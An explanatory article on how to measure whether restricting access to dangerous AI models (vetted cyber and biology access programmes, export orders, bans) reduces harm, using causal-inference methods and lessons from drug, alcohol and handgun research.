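# Evaluating restrictions on access to dangerous AI capabilities

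## Access restrictions and how a policy's effect is measured

An access restriction on artificial intelligence (AI) is any measure that limits who can use an AI model's capabilities. It may be a law, a company's policy or a technical barrier, such as a filter that blocks certain requests. In June 2026 R&D World, a trade magazine, reported that several AI companies had since April offered their most powerful models only to customers they had vetted. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American developers, were the first to do this, with models for hacking and biology. Google followed in September.

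Restricting access to a dangerous model does not necessarily reduce harm. The restriction can be useless if attackers already have an equally good alternative. Even if it keeps attackers out, it can do damage by also keeping out people who would have used the model to repair software. Measuring the restriction's effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Medicine and the social sciences have methods for this problem, which can be applied to AI with some difficulty.

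### Dangerous capabilities, and where the model runs

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that would materially help a person cause serious harm. OpenAI has one of the more exact definitions in use, in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. (A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw its makers do not yet know about.) In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at that level.

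The threshold is based on what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. An engineer who wants to fix a flaw has to find it first, and so does an attacker who wants to exploit it. Because the skill is "dual use" in this sense, companies mostly limit which customers can use it instead of removing it from the model.

People can access an AI capability in two ways. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes closed models, which people can reach only through an interface the developer controls, and open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone may download, run and alter. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers, so the provider can monitor use, refuse a request or close the account. Someone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without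 anyone's permission.

Hurel and colleagues also distinguish a model from a system, which is the model together with its interface, safety filters and setting. Companies now apply many of their restrictions in the system. Anthropic, for instance, runs the same Claude models behind different filters for different customers. Anyone who runs a copy of a model's weights on their own computer can leave the filters out.

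### Kinds of restriction

The bluntest restriction is to deny everyone a capability. According to *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the help page for Anthropic's vetting scheme, even approved security professionals may not use Claude for extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data, physical damage or denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it fails.

Vetted access is hosted access for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. It has become the usual way to offer advanced hacking capabilities. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it withheld the model from the public and gave it to nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, under the name Project Glasswing. It later invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including power, water and telecom companies and healthcare providers, according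 to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic chose partners by how severe the effects of an attack on them would be, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for its other models. The result has three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
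|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; review with the US government |

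An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team (staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses) must undergo background checks, use devices the company controls and show evidence of past work, such as a professional certificate or a redacted test report. Anthropic keeps users' data to look for misuse, with some exemptions, and can withdraw access at its discretion. Vetting was still in place at the end of November, when Anthropic announced the newest version, Mythos 5.2, for verified government security teams (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

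OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, opened in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April the company began expanding it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and gave the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model tuned to refuse less security work (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, 2026). A wider programme, Daybreak, followed in June and later gained two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models specially trained to find and exploit flaws.

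OpenAI planned to release Astra to the public with its advanced hacking skills blocked. A group of testers got the full tools, and OpenAI promised access through Daybreak Blue afterwards. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the company conceded the limits would also stop some legitimate repair work.

Biology has a similar arrangement. On 16 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other life-science research. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that, to get access, an organisation must work to improve human health, do legitimate research and keep strong security and governance controls. Amgen and Moderna were among the first customers.

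Vetted access can also be brief. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 for selected partners in a programme called Fairwind, which checked organisations, limited use to approved teams and banned them from reselling or sharing their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. On 13 October, Google opened the model to developers, businesses and paying subscribers. Free users still had to wait, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*, though by then the barrier was price rather than vetting.

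Some restrictions depend on country or nationality. GPT-Rosalind was at first available only to American customers, as The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* reported. An 11 September update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. Governments can also impose such restrictions. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access to Mythos in June 2026 under a US export order, while some early American testers kept theirs. ENISA has also had cyber models from OpenAI, as OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* records, so losing one provider does not necessarily mean losing the capability.

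A law can go further and forbid people to release or hold weights. The American rules that R&D World described in June 2026 were much narrower. The Commerce Department and the Navy had blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, on government devices. Several states had also restricted it, and a bill in Congress would have barred such models from federal agencies. Rules for government devices don't stop private citizens from downloading the weights.

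### From rule to harm

If a restriction reduces harm, it does so by changing who has access to a capability. Access affects what people attempt and how often they succeed, and their successes determine the harm.

Some invented numbers show how the links combine. Suppose 1,000 people would use a certain model for break-ins over a year, and that 5% of them would succeed with it but only 2% without it. The provider bars all 1,000. Of these, 600 really do go without, and 400 get the capability anyway, through a borrowed account or another company's equally good model. The rule then prevents

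600 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 18

successful break-ins, where a perfect barrier would have prevented 30. The gap of three percentage points is the uplift, the increase in success that access brings. Those among the 400 who went to another company are a case of displacement. To get from 18 break-ins to harm, one multiplies by the average damage of each. If any of these factors is close to zero then so is the product, and that is why proof of a model's power does not amount to proof that restricting it helps. The sum also treats the 600 and the 400 as equally able. If the people who get round the rule are also those with the most to gain from the model, the true figure is below 18.

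Evidence is plentiful for the early steps in this chain and scarce for the later ones. Providers know who applied, whom they approved and what each tier permits. But the number of approved users can mislead, because approval may barely change which requests a model fulfils. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports OpenAI's own figures, which TechRadar could not verify, for the share of a set of security requests fulfilled: 1.5% by the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol model, 2.0% by the same model under Daybreak Blue, and 95.0% by the specialised model in Daybreak Red.

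Providers' records of the accounts they close show what people attempt. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Such a count covers only people the company caught on its own service, and it rises when detection improves as well as when misuse grows.

Testers can directly study what access lets people achieve. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement over earlier models on simulated attacks with many steps. Anthropic addressed the policy question more closely by testing its own access tiers. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated attack challenges, with five attempts at each, behind the safeguards of each tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports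 that with no vetted access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 and four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none and 34 succeeded. That 68% success rate is practically the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports for the model with no safeguards.

This is good evidence that the tiers differ in what they let through. It is weaker than 50 attempts might suggest, because the attempts covered only ten distinct challenges and all four successes could have come from one or two of them. It also isn't evidence about the 400 people in the example above, because the test counts a blocked attempt as a failure even though a blocked criminal can try a different company's model the same afternoon.

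Harm itself appears in breach reports, insurance claims and police files. These records are hard to connect to any particular restriction, because the victim of a break-in can rarely tell whether the intruder used a model, or which one. Measuring the effect on biological attacks is even harder, because the number of attacks is hopefully zero both before and after a rule, so comparing the two counts can't show what the rule did. Judgements about biological attacks therefore have to rest on the earlier links.

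### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the restriction. Any claim that a policy worked assumes a counterfactual, often an unstated one. For example, according to R&D World, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with help from Mythos, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. The earlier result is only a rough estimate of what Mozilla would have found without Mythos, because the engineers may also have searched harder the second time, or searched different code.

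Companies also make the effect of access restrictions harder to measure by introducing several safeguards at once. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists access control as one of five current practices, alongside filtering training data, further training of the finished model, monitoring, and testing before release. If misuse of a model stays low, the cause may be access control or any of the other four.

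A randomised trial deals with this by letting chance alone decide who gets access. If the groups are large, they will be alike on average in skill, motive and everything else, so a later difference comes from access. Giving attack tools to a random half of a country's criminals would be unethical, so researchers who study harm use volunteers and harmless substitute tasks. Trials with defenders would be easier. In late 2026 Anthropic's Red Team reviews were overrunning their two-week target because of demand, and a provider with a queue of qualified applicants could admit them in random order and compare the early teams with those still waiting. The method also requires that one group's treatment not affect the other group, and this condition could easily fail here. If an admitted team repairs software that everybody uses, the waiting teams become safer too, and the trial understates the benefit.

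When a restriction is not assigned at random, investigators can use a difference-in-differences comparison, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. For example, if a provider withdraws a model from country A but keeps selling it in country B, investigators can count the successful attacks launched from each country per month and compare the change in A with the change in B.

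| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (model withdrawn) | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Country B (model on sale) | 80 | 120 | +40 |

Attacks from country A rose from 100 to 110 a month after the withdrawal, while attacks from country B rose by 40. If attacks from country A would otherwise have risen by 40 too, they would have reached 140, so the withdrawal prevented 30 a month. A simple before-and-after comparison makes the withdrawal look like a failure because it leaves out any rise that would have happened without the withdrawal.

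The estimate depends on that "if", which statisticians call the parallel-trends assumption. It holds that without the policy, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Assuming the same percentage change instead gives a different result. Country B's attacks rose by half, and if country A's would also have risen by half, they would have reached 150, which makes the effect 40 instead of 30. The estimate is also wrong if attackers move between the countries. Suppose ten of country B's 120 attacks came from people who had left country A to get the model. Without the withdrawal, country B would have had 110 attacks, a rise of 30, and country A would have had 130. That makes 240 attacks across both countries, compared with the 230 that took place, so the policy prevented ten attacks, a third of the first estimate.

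This method could be applied to the months when GPT-Rosalind was available only in the United States, with laboratories abroad as the unaffected group. That would require the strong assumption that companies like Amgen and Moderna would otherwise have followed the same trend as those laboratories.

When a rule reaches everyone at once, there is no unaffected group for comparison. An interrupted time series instead compares what happened after the rule with what the earlier trend predicted. If attacks had risen by five a month for two years and stood at 160 just before a rule, the trend would predict 190 six months later. An actual count of 170 suggests that the rule prevented 20 attacks that month. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else important happened at the same time. The second assumption usually fails in AI. One tracker that R&D World cites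 put the median gap between a leading company's major releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026, so a six-month series would typically include several new models from each company. Restrictions as short as Argon's, which lasted two weeks, also leave very few data points for estimating a trend.

All of these designs leave open whom to count as restricted when some people get round the rule. The intention-to-treat effect, a term from medical trials, is the effect of being offered or denied access, whatever people then do. For example, we can compare the 1,000 barred users described earlier with 1,000 otherwise identical users whom the provider does not bar. In the unbarred group, 50 succeed. In the barred group, 12 of the 600 who go without access succeed, as do 20 of the 400 who get round the rule, for a total of 32. The intention-to-treat effect is therefore 18 fewer successes per 1,000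 people barred.

The estimate that includes the 400 people who got round the rule is lower, but it is usually the right one for deciding whether to keep a restriction, because evasion is part of what happens under the policy. If they were excluded because the rule didn't really affect them, the comparison would be 2% against 5%, or 30 fewer per 1,000, which is what a perfect barrier would achieve. Excluding them can also bias the comparison, since people who get round rules are probably more skilled or more determined than those who give up.

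Estimating a restriction's effect requires barred and unbarred groups that are comparable from the start, and results for everyone in both groups, including people who have stopped using the service. The second requirement tends to be harder for an AI provider to meet, because its logs end when a barred user switches to a competitor or an open-weight model.

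## Separating the effects of possession, prohibition and enforcement

When a government bans a hacking model, three things can change the amount of harm: fewer people have the model, having it becomes an offence, and the authorities start looking for people who still have it. A study that reports one figure for "the ban" combines these effects. That figure is enough for choosing between this ban and no ban, but it is little help to an official who wants to know whether to enforce the ban harder, or whether it would have most of its effect with no enforcement at all.

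Researchers on drug policy have argued about the same problem since at least the 1990s, and the distinction comes from them.

### Harms of use, of illegality and of enforcement

*Assessing alternative drug control regimes* (MacCoun, Reuter and Schelling, 1996) lists nearly 50 kinds of harm connected with illegal drugs. It classifies each by who mainly bears it and by whether its main cause is drug use, the drug's illegal status or the enforcement of the law. According to *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime* (MacCoun and Martin, 2008), the 1996 paper attributed over half of the categories to illegal status or enforcement. *Philosophical Underpinnings* (MacCoun and Reuter, 2001) uses a coarser division, attributing each harm either to drug use or to "drug laws and their enforcement". Under this division, addiction and accidents during intoxication result mostly from use. MacCoun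 and Reuter give the violence of illicit markets as an example of a harm that prohibition may itself cause.

"Over half" is a count of categories, so it doesn't mean that the law causes over half of the damage. Police costs and the loss of personal liberty each count as one category, and nobody knows how to quantify the loss of liberty.

In *Drug Prohibition and Violence*, the economist Miron compares three explanations for the link between drugs and violence. Drug use might make people violent, trafficking might be violent by nature, or prohibition might make the trade violent by pushing it underground, where a dealer can't sue over an unpaid debt. Miron favours the last explanation, but adds that a ban causes little violence unless enforcement is substantial.

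He has two main reasons. First, most bans contain exceptions, such as doctors' prescriptions, and when enforcement is lax these exceptions meet much of the demand legally. Second, dealers find peaceful ways to settle disputes, such as dividing up a market, but an arrest can disrupt these arrangements and the remaining dealers may fight over the arrested dealer's customers. On this account, passing a law and making arrests to enforce it can have very different effects.

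Miron agrees with MacCoun and Reuter that the side effects of a drug ban depend heavily on how strictly officials enforce it, but they disagree about the effects of a weakly enforced ban. In a review of MacCoun and Reuter's book for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, Miron describes them as arguing that reducing enforcement would bring most of the benefits of legalisation, while full legalisation would substantially increase drug use. He finds it puzzling that a weakly enforced ban would have only mild side effects yet still keep consumption much lower.

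MacCoun and Reuter argue that even a weakly enforced ban limits commerce by preventing advertising and open retail sale. Miron replies that drugs are widely available under strict bans too, and that advertising may mostly move customers between brands. They disagree about how much a ban achieves with little enforcement, and a study that treats prohibition and enforcement as one policy can't settle that. The commercial argument looks fairly strong for AI models, because a large company with lawyers and shareholders would probably stop selling a banned model before anyone came to check.

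### Definitions

Let L be 1 if there is a prohibition and 0 if there isn't. Let E be the amount of enforcement, with E = 0 for none and E = e for a given amount. Let A be 1 if a person has access to a model, either by holding a copy or by being able to use one that somebody else hosts, and 0 if they don't. Y(L, E, A) is the chance that this person causes harm under that combination.

Access isn't a free choice for the evaluator, since the rule and its enforcement help to determine who has it. A(L, E) is the access a person ends up with under a given rule and amount of enforcement. Averaging over everyone concerned, the three effects are:

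- Possession: Y(L, E, 1) − Y(L, E, 0), the difference that access makes when the rule and the enforcement stay the same.
- Prohibition: Y(1, 0, A(1, 0)) − Y(0, 0, A(0, 0)), the difference that the rule makes when nobody applies it.
- Enforcement: Y(1, e, A(1, e)) − Y(1, 0, A(1, 0)), the difference that applying the rule makes once the rule exists.

The effects of prohibition and enforcement add up to the total effect of an enforced ban. The effect of possession measures how much outcomes change when a person gains or loses access, and is not part of that sum. Its definition includes L and E because it can differ between regimes.

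The total effect can also be divided by whether it works through access. Part of it occurs because fewer people have the capability, so fewer use it to do harm. The rest occurs among people whose access doesn't change. Statisticians call the first part the indirect effect, the second part the direct effect, and access the "mediator".

Harm among people who keep access can rise for several reasons. They may work in secret, so that colleagues miss problems they would otherwise have noticed. They may move to less-monitored tools, such as by downloading another model's weights after losing a hosted account. They may also fail to report harm. Miron gives the example of a drug user who is robbed of something other than drugs and avoids the police because a complaint could expose him to drug charges. Similarly, a security researcher with a forbidden copy of a model might not report an intrusion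 she had used it to find.

A ban can even affect people who never had access. Miron notes that police who enforce a drug ban have less time to investigate robbery and homicide, and the same would apply to computer crime investigators who had to enforce a ban on AI capabilities.

A direct effect is one that doesn't pass through the chosen mediator, so what counts as direct depends on how the mediator is defined. If A is 1 when a person has access and 0 otherwise, it stays at 1 when someone switches from a hosted model to an unmonitored private copy, and any extra harm counts as a direct effect. If A had separate values for no access, hosted access and a private copy, the same harm would be an effect through access. Both definitions are legitimate, but researchers have to state which they use. The example below uses the two-valued one.

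### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 people who would misuse a hacking model if they could, 400 have access under open supply. An unenforced ban reduces this to 350, and an enforced ban to 250. A person has a 2% chance of causing harm with access and a 0.5% chance without it. Once enforcement begins, the people who still have access move to unmonitored copies, and their chance of causing harm rises to 2.4%.

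| Regime | People with access | Chance of harm with access | Chance of harm without access | Expected number of harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open supply | 400 | 2% | 0.5% | 11 |
| Ban without enforcement | 350 | 2% | 0.5% | 10.25 |
| Ban with enforcement | 250 | 2.4% | 0.5% | 9.75 |

The top row, for example, comes from 400 × 0.02 + 600 × 0.005 = 8 + 3 = 11.

Prohibition changes harm by 10.25 − 11 = −0.75, and enforcement changes it by a further 9.75 − 10.25 = −0.5. Enforcement prevented less harm than prohibition, even though it removed access from 100 people and prohibition from only 50, because it also made the remaining 250 people more dangerous. That added 250 × 0.004 = 1.0 to the harm, offsetting two-thirds of the 1.5 reduction from removing access. An evaluator who counted only the people cut off would wrongly rank enforcement as more effective.

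A small increase in the chance of harm among the remaining 250, to above 2.9%, would make the enforced ban more harmful than open supply. Enforcement could also divert investigators from ordinary computer crime. If that raised the risk among the 750 people without access from 0.5% to 0.6%, it would add 0.75 expected harms and cancel more than half of the ban's benefit.

Drug policy has a standard formula for this kind of calculation. MacCoun and Martin define total harm as the average harm per dose, times the number of users, times the quantity each consumes. They complain that policymakers judge success almost entirely by the number of users. In *Comments on "Rethinking America's Illegal Drug Policy"*, MacCoun (2011) regards legalisation as a hard question because if it raised use but lowered the harm per dose, total harm could rise or fall. The example above reverses these changes, with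 fewer holders but more harm from each.

### Why the shares depend on the order

The overall change of −1.25 combines the effect of fewer people having access with the change among those who keep it. The obvious way to separate the two is to go from open supply to the enforced ban in two steps, changing one thing at a time.

If access changes first, reducing the number of people with access from 400 to 250 while their risk stays at 2% lowers expected harm by 2.25, from 11 to 8.75. Raising the risk of those 250 people to 2.4% then adds 1.0, bringing expected harm to 9.75. If risk changes first, raising it to 2.4% for all 400 people increases expected harm by 1.6, from 11 to 12.6. Reducing their number to 250 then subtracts 2.85, which again gives 9.75.

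| What changes first | Part through access | Part among people with access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | −2.25 | +1.0 | −1.25 |
| Risk | −2.85 | +1.6 | −1.25 |

The total is the same by either route because both start at 11 and end at 9.75. Those two figures describe situations that could occur, while the intermediate figures, 8.75 and 12.6, exist only in the calculation.

The shares differ because of the 150 people who lose access. If access changes first, they are already excluded when the risk rises. If risk changes first, the calculation adds 0.4 percentage points of risk for each of them, or 150 × 0.004 = 0.6 harms, then subtracts the same 0.6 when they lose access. These harms never occurred, but the calculation counts them once as caused by the ban and once as prevented by it.

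In symbols, let N be the number of people, a the share with access, r the risk with access and q the risk without it. Expected harm is

N × [q + a(r − q)].

If the ban changes access, a, from a₀ to a₁ and risk, r, from r₀ to r₁, the two ways of splitting the total differ by N(a₁ − a₀)(r₁ − r₀). Here the difference is 1,000 × (−0.15) × 0.004 = −0.6. It is zero only if the ban leaves access or risk unchanged.

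Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014) treat the general problem in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*. With one mediator, there are two valid ways to split a total effect. They differ by the "mediated interaction", and in many settings it is somewhat arbitrary which part of the effect should include it. The number of valid splits grows quickly with more mediators. One could treat enforcement as a mediator too, since officials enforce a rule only if it exists, and enforcement then affects access. The rule can now change harm through enforcement alone, through access alone, through both in turn, or through neither. Daniel and colleagues count 24 valid ways to divide the total effect in a chain like this.

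They suggest summarising the possible splits by averaging over them. In the example, this gives −2.55 through access and +1.3 among people who have access, which do add up to −1.25. But it's hard to think of a decision that would depend on those averages.

Asking a specific question usually settles the order. A government with an enforced ban might ask how much it would gain by keeping the remaining holders off unmonitored copies. There are 250 of them, so the answer is 1.0. It might instead ask how much worse things would get if 150 people regained access and went straight to unmonitored copies, and then the answer is 2.85. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) interprets such quantities in the same practical way, using the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease, so the drug company asks whether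 the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches.

Pearl's "natural" effects are both measured against the old regime. The natural indirect effect is the change that would occur if open supply continued but each person had only the access they would have had under the ban. In the example, it is −2.25. The natural direct effect is the change that would occur if the ban were in force but everybody kept the access they had before, which is +1.6. These sum to −0.65, but the total effect is −1.25 because it also includes an interaction of −0.6. A report that gives only Pearl's two figures will therefore appear not to add up.

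One way out is to report the interaction separately. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* describes a decomposition into four parts, and applied to the example it gives:

- 0 for the effect the ban would have if nobody had access;
- +1.6 for the extra risk the ban would create among the original 400 holders;
- −2.25 for the loss of access at the old level of risk;
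- −0.6 for the extra risk that 150 of the holders never carried, because they lost access.

These sum to −1.25, and we don't have to pick an order. But this approach adds a fourth number that most readers will find hard to interpret.

Order-dependence also makes it hard to answer the drug researchers' question about the main source of each harm, because some harms need two causes at once. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical example in which a drug activates certain proteins and the drug and proteins then attack the disease together. Neither works without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the patient recovers. Similarly, a death from badly made heroin requires both a person who uses heroin and an illegal market with no quality control. Removing either cause would have prevented the death, so there is no correct percentage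 of it to attribute to prohibition.

### When the people who keep access were different all along

The example assumes that the ban raised the holders' risk from 2% to 2.4%. An investigator would have to infer this increase, and could get it badly wrong.

Suppose the 400 people with access under open supply differed in skill from the start. The 250 skilled people each had a 2.4% chance of causing harm, and the 150 less skilled people each had a 1.33% chance. Together they cause 6 + 2 = 8 harms, an average of 2%. The enforced ban then shuts out the 150 less skilled people and changes nothing for the rest. The investigator sees 400 holders with an average risk of 2% before the ban and 250 holders with an average risk of 2.4% after it. Total harm falls from 11 to 9.75.

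These figures are the same as before, but now the ban hasn't made anybody more dangerous. The whole change of −1.25 comes from 150 people losing access that was worth relatively little to them. The government should therefore worry that its enforcement catches only amateurs, rather than that it drives people to unmonitored copies, as in the original story. Drug researchers have good reason to take this second story seriously because, as MacCoun and Martin point out, the heaviest users cause a disproportionate share of the harm.

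A trial that randomly assigned regions to a ban or to open supply would measure the policy's total effect, but it wouldn't show which people in the open regions would have kept their access under a ban. Pearl explains that this would require observing the same people under both regimes, which is rarely possible.

The alternative is to make assumptions, but two of those that Daniel and colleagues list look doubtful here. The investigator must have measured everything that affects both access and harm, and skill is likely to go unmeasured. Their standard conditions also require that the ban not change anything that affects both access and harm. A ban could easily violate this by sending people to criminal forums, where they may obtain a copy of the model and also learn how to attack a hospital. The investigator then can't tell whether the model or what they learned on the forum caused the harm.

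### Comparisons that isolate each effect

The separate effects of possession, prohibition and enforcement are easier to estimate than the paths. Each estimate requires a comparison in which only one of the three changes.

| Comparison | Effect it isolates | Result in the example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different enforcement | Enforcement | 0.5 fewer harms per 1,000 would-be misusers | Officials may enforce harder where harm is already rising |
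| Same enforcement capacity, different rule | Prohibition, provided nobody uses the capacity to apply the rule | 0.75 fewer harms per 1,000 would-be misusers | Enforcement starts as soon as the rule does |
| Same regime, access assigned at random | Possession | 15 more harms per 1,000 people given access under open supply, or 19 more under the enforced ban | Volunteers may behave unlike real misusers |

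When the Netherlands allowed retail sale of cannabis, it changed enforcement more than formal law, which MacCoun calls de facto legalisation. Researchers can also follow a single country over time. *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol* (Miron, 1999) relates the American homicide rate to the intensity of enforcement. Such studies risk reverse causation, because a government may crack down in response to violence.

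The effect of relaxing a law is hard to isolate because police often reduce enforcement at about the same time. The Independent Institute's summary of Miron's book *Drug War Crimes* attributes lower violence in places that decriminalised marijuana to reduced enforcement, not simply to lighter penalties for users. A before-and-after study of the legal change alone could wrongly attribute the effects of reduced enforcement to the statute.

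The rule can also take more than two forms. MacCoun and Reuter, in *Evaluating alternative cannabis regimes*, distinguish decriminalisation, which removes criminal penalties for possession, from legalisation, which permits production and sale. A law on AI models could likewise forbid selling a model without restricting people who already have a copy. "L = 1" stands for one particular rule, and an estimate for that rule need not apply to another.

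The comparison of rules holds enforcement *capacity* (staff, tools and budget) fixed because an agency can't do the same enforcement work when there is no rule to enforce. In the example, introducing a ban where a fully staffed agency is ready to enforce it reduces expected harm from 11 to 9.75, which is the combined effect of prohibition and enforcement. Measuring the effect of prohibition alone (−0.75) requires a place where the agency doesn't enforce the new rule, or a period after the rule takes effect and before enforcement begins. That period must be long enough for people to respond to the law, and even then they may be responding partly to the enforcement they expect later.

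Random assignment of access is the most practical of the three for AI, since a researcher can use volunteers and a harmless task. But the trial measures the value of access only under its own conditions. If the volunteers use a hosted model with monitoring, the result in the example would be 1.5 percentage points, while people who hold unmonitored copies under an enforced ban gain 1.9 points. A government that used the smaller figure to predict harm after a ban would underestimate the harm from people who still had copies. The trial also wouldn't measure how many such people there would be.

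### Three awkward cases

If a law is not enforced, E is zero, so any effect is an effect of prohibition. This includes deterrence, even though some people obey because they expect enforcement that never comes. Under the definitions above, their obedience is still an effect of prohibition because nobody has done any work to apply the rule. MacCoun lists deterrence among the ways in which law influences drug use, along with price, availability, stigma and the attraction of forbidden fruit. Deterrence without enforcement may not last. If people learn that nothing happens to offenders, access could creep back from 350 towards 400, so a study done in the first month would overstate the long-run effect. Forbidden fruit has the opposite effect to deterrence. If enough people wanted a model because it was illegal, the rule alone could raise the number who have it.

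When a company refuses requests that no law requires it to refuse, it's more useful to let L stand for the rule under study, here the company's own policy, than for the law. If L meant the law, L would be 0 and the definitions would not cover prohibition. With L as the company's policy, the policy is the prohibition, and blocking requests or closing accounts is the enforcement. A company can change the first without much change in the second. When OpenAI approved users for Daybreak Blue, it changed what they were allowed to do but, by its own figures, hardly changed what the filters let through.

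Some side effects of a legal ban should be weaker when a company sets the rule instead. A person who breaks a company's terms risks losing an account rather than going to prison, so they have less reason to hide from the police or avoid reporting a crime. Blocked users could be just as likely to move to unmonitored tools, because that depends on what they can find elsewhere.

A ban is hardest to classify when a provider carries it out by switching the model off. If the provider obeys the government's order without any raid or fine, its compliance looks like an effect of prohibition alone. The model's users, however, lose access whether or not they are willing to obey. Whether the shutdown counts as prohibition or enforcement therefore depends on whose behaviour one is studying. Since the users are the people who might cause the harm, it makes sense to count it as enforcement, and as very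 effective enforcement for that hosted model.

The shutdown also removes the comparison that would separate the effect of the ban from the effect of enforcing it. In the example, suppose all 400 people used the hosted model and 250 of them found unmonitored copies of another model after the shutdown. Expected harm falls from 11 to 9.75 in a day. The middle row of the table, where the ban exists and 350 people ignore it, never occurs, so no data on these users can divide the 1.25 reduction between the ban and its enforcement. An investigator could still try to find out how many people got access elsewhere and how dangerous they became, but would have to look outside the provider's logs.

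## What bans on alcohol, drugs and firearms show about each effect

Older bans allow comparisons that the sudden shutdown of an AI model does not. Some American states banned alcohol while others allowed it, and police forces have changed how they treat an offence while the law stayed the same. Researchers have used these differences to estimate the effects of possession, prohibition and enforcement separately, though rarely all three for the same product.

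### Possession: handguns and suicide

Almost every lawful gun transfer in California goes through a licensed dealer, who reports it to the state. *Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California* (Studdert, Zhang et al., 2020) linked these reports to voter rolls and death records. For up to 12 years, the study followed 26.3 million adults who had no earlier handgun on record, and 676,425 of them acquired a handgun during that time.

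The study compares periods when people owned a handgun with periods when they did not, among people in the same neighbourhood, adjusting for age, sex, race and ownership of rifles or shotguns. The results are hazard ratios, meaning the owners' death rate divided by the non-owners'. For suicide by any method, the ratio was 3.34 for men and 7.16 for women. For suicide by firearm, it was 7.82 for men and 35.15 for women. Before adjustment, there were about 48 suicides per 100,000 person-years among owners and 9 among non-owners.

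Suicide attempts are often impulsive, most people survive them, and survival depends heavily on the method. A gun makes an attempt more likely to be fatal, much as uplift made attempts more likely to succeed in the earlier examples.

The main weakness is that people choose whether to buy a gun. Owners were more likely than non-owners to be male (78% against 44%), white and from outside the cities. They also had a 20% lower death rate from all causes, mostly because fewer of them died of common chronic diseases. Owning a handgun doesn't prevent those diseases, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. Studdert and colleagues point out that buyers have to be fit enough to visit a dealer and have enough money to buy a gun.

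These differences would make owners look safer. The concern is that owners may have been more suicidal to begin with. If so, one might expect them to kill themselves more often by other methods too, but male owners did so less often than non-owners, and female owners did so about as often. This comparison could miss a higher underlying risk, though, because a suicidal person who has a gun may use it instead of another method.

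Studdert and colleagues also looked at deaths from lung cancer, alcoholic liver disease and endocarditis, a heart infection common among people who inject drugs. They served as indirect signs of smoking, heavy drinking and injecting drugs, which are associated with suicide but aren't directly recorded in the state's data. Owners had lower death rates from the first two diseases. Their death rate from endocarditis was higher, but there were so few deaths that the difference could be due to chance.

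The timing of the deaths tells us more.

| Time since applying to buy the first handgun | Firearm suicides among owners | Rate per 100,000 person-years | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 days (compulsory wait) | 1 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 11–30 days | 172 | 471 | 100.1 |
| 31–90 days | 154 | 147 | 16.6 |
| 91–365 days | 251 | 61 | 12.4 |
| Second and third years | 309 | 46 | 5.4 |
| Years 4–6 | 194 | 19 | 1.6 |
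| Years 7–12 | 119 | 14 | 2.6 |

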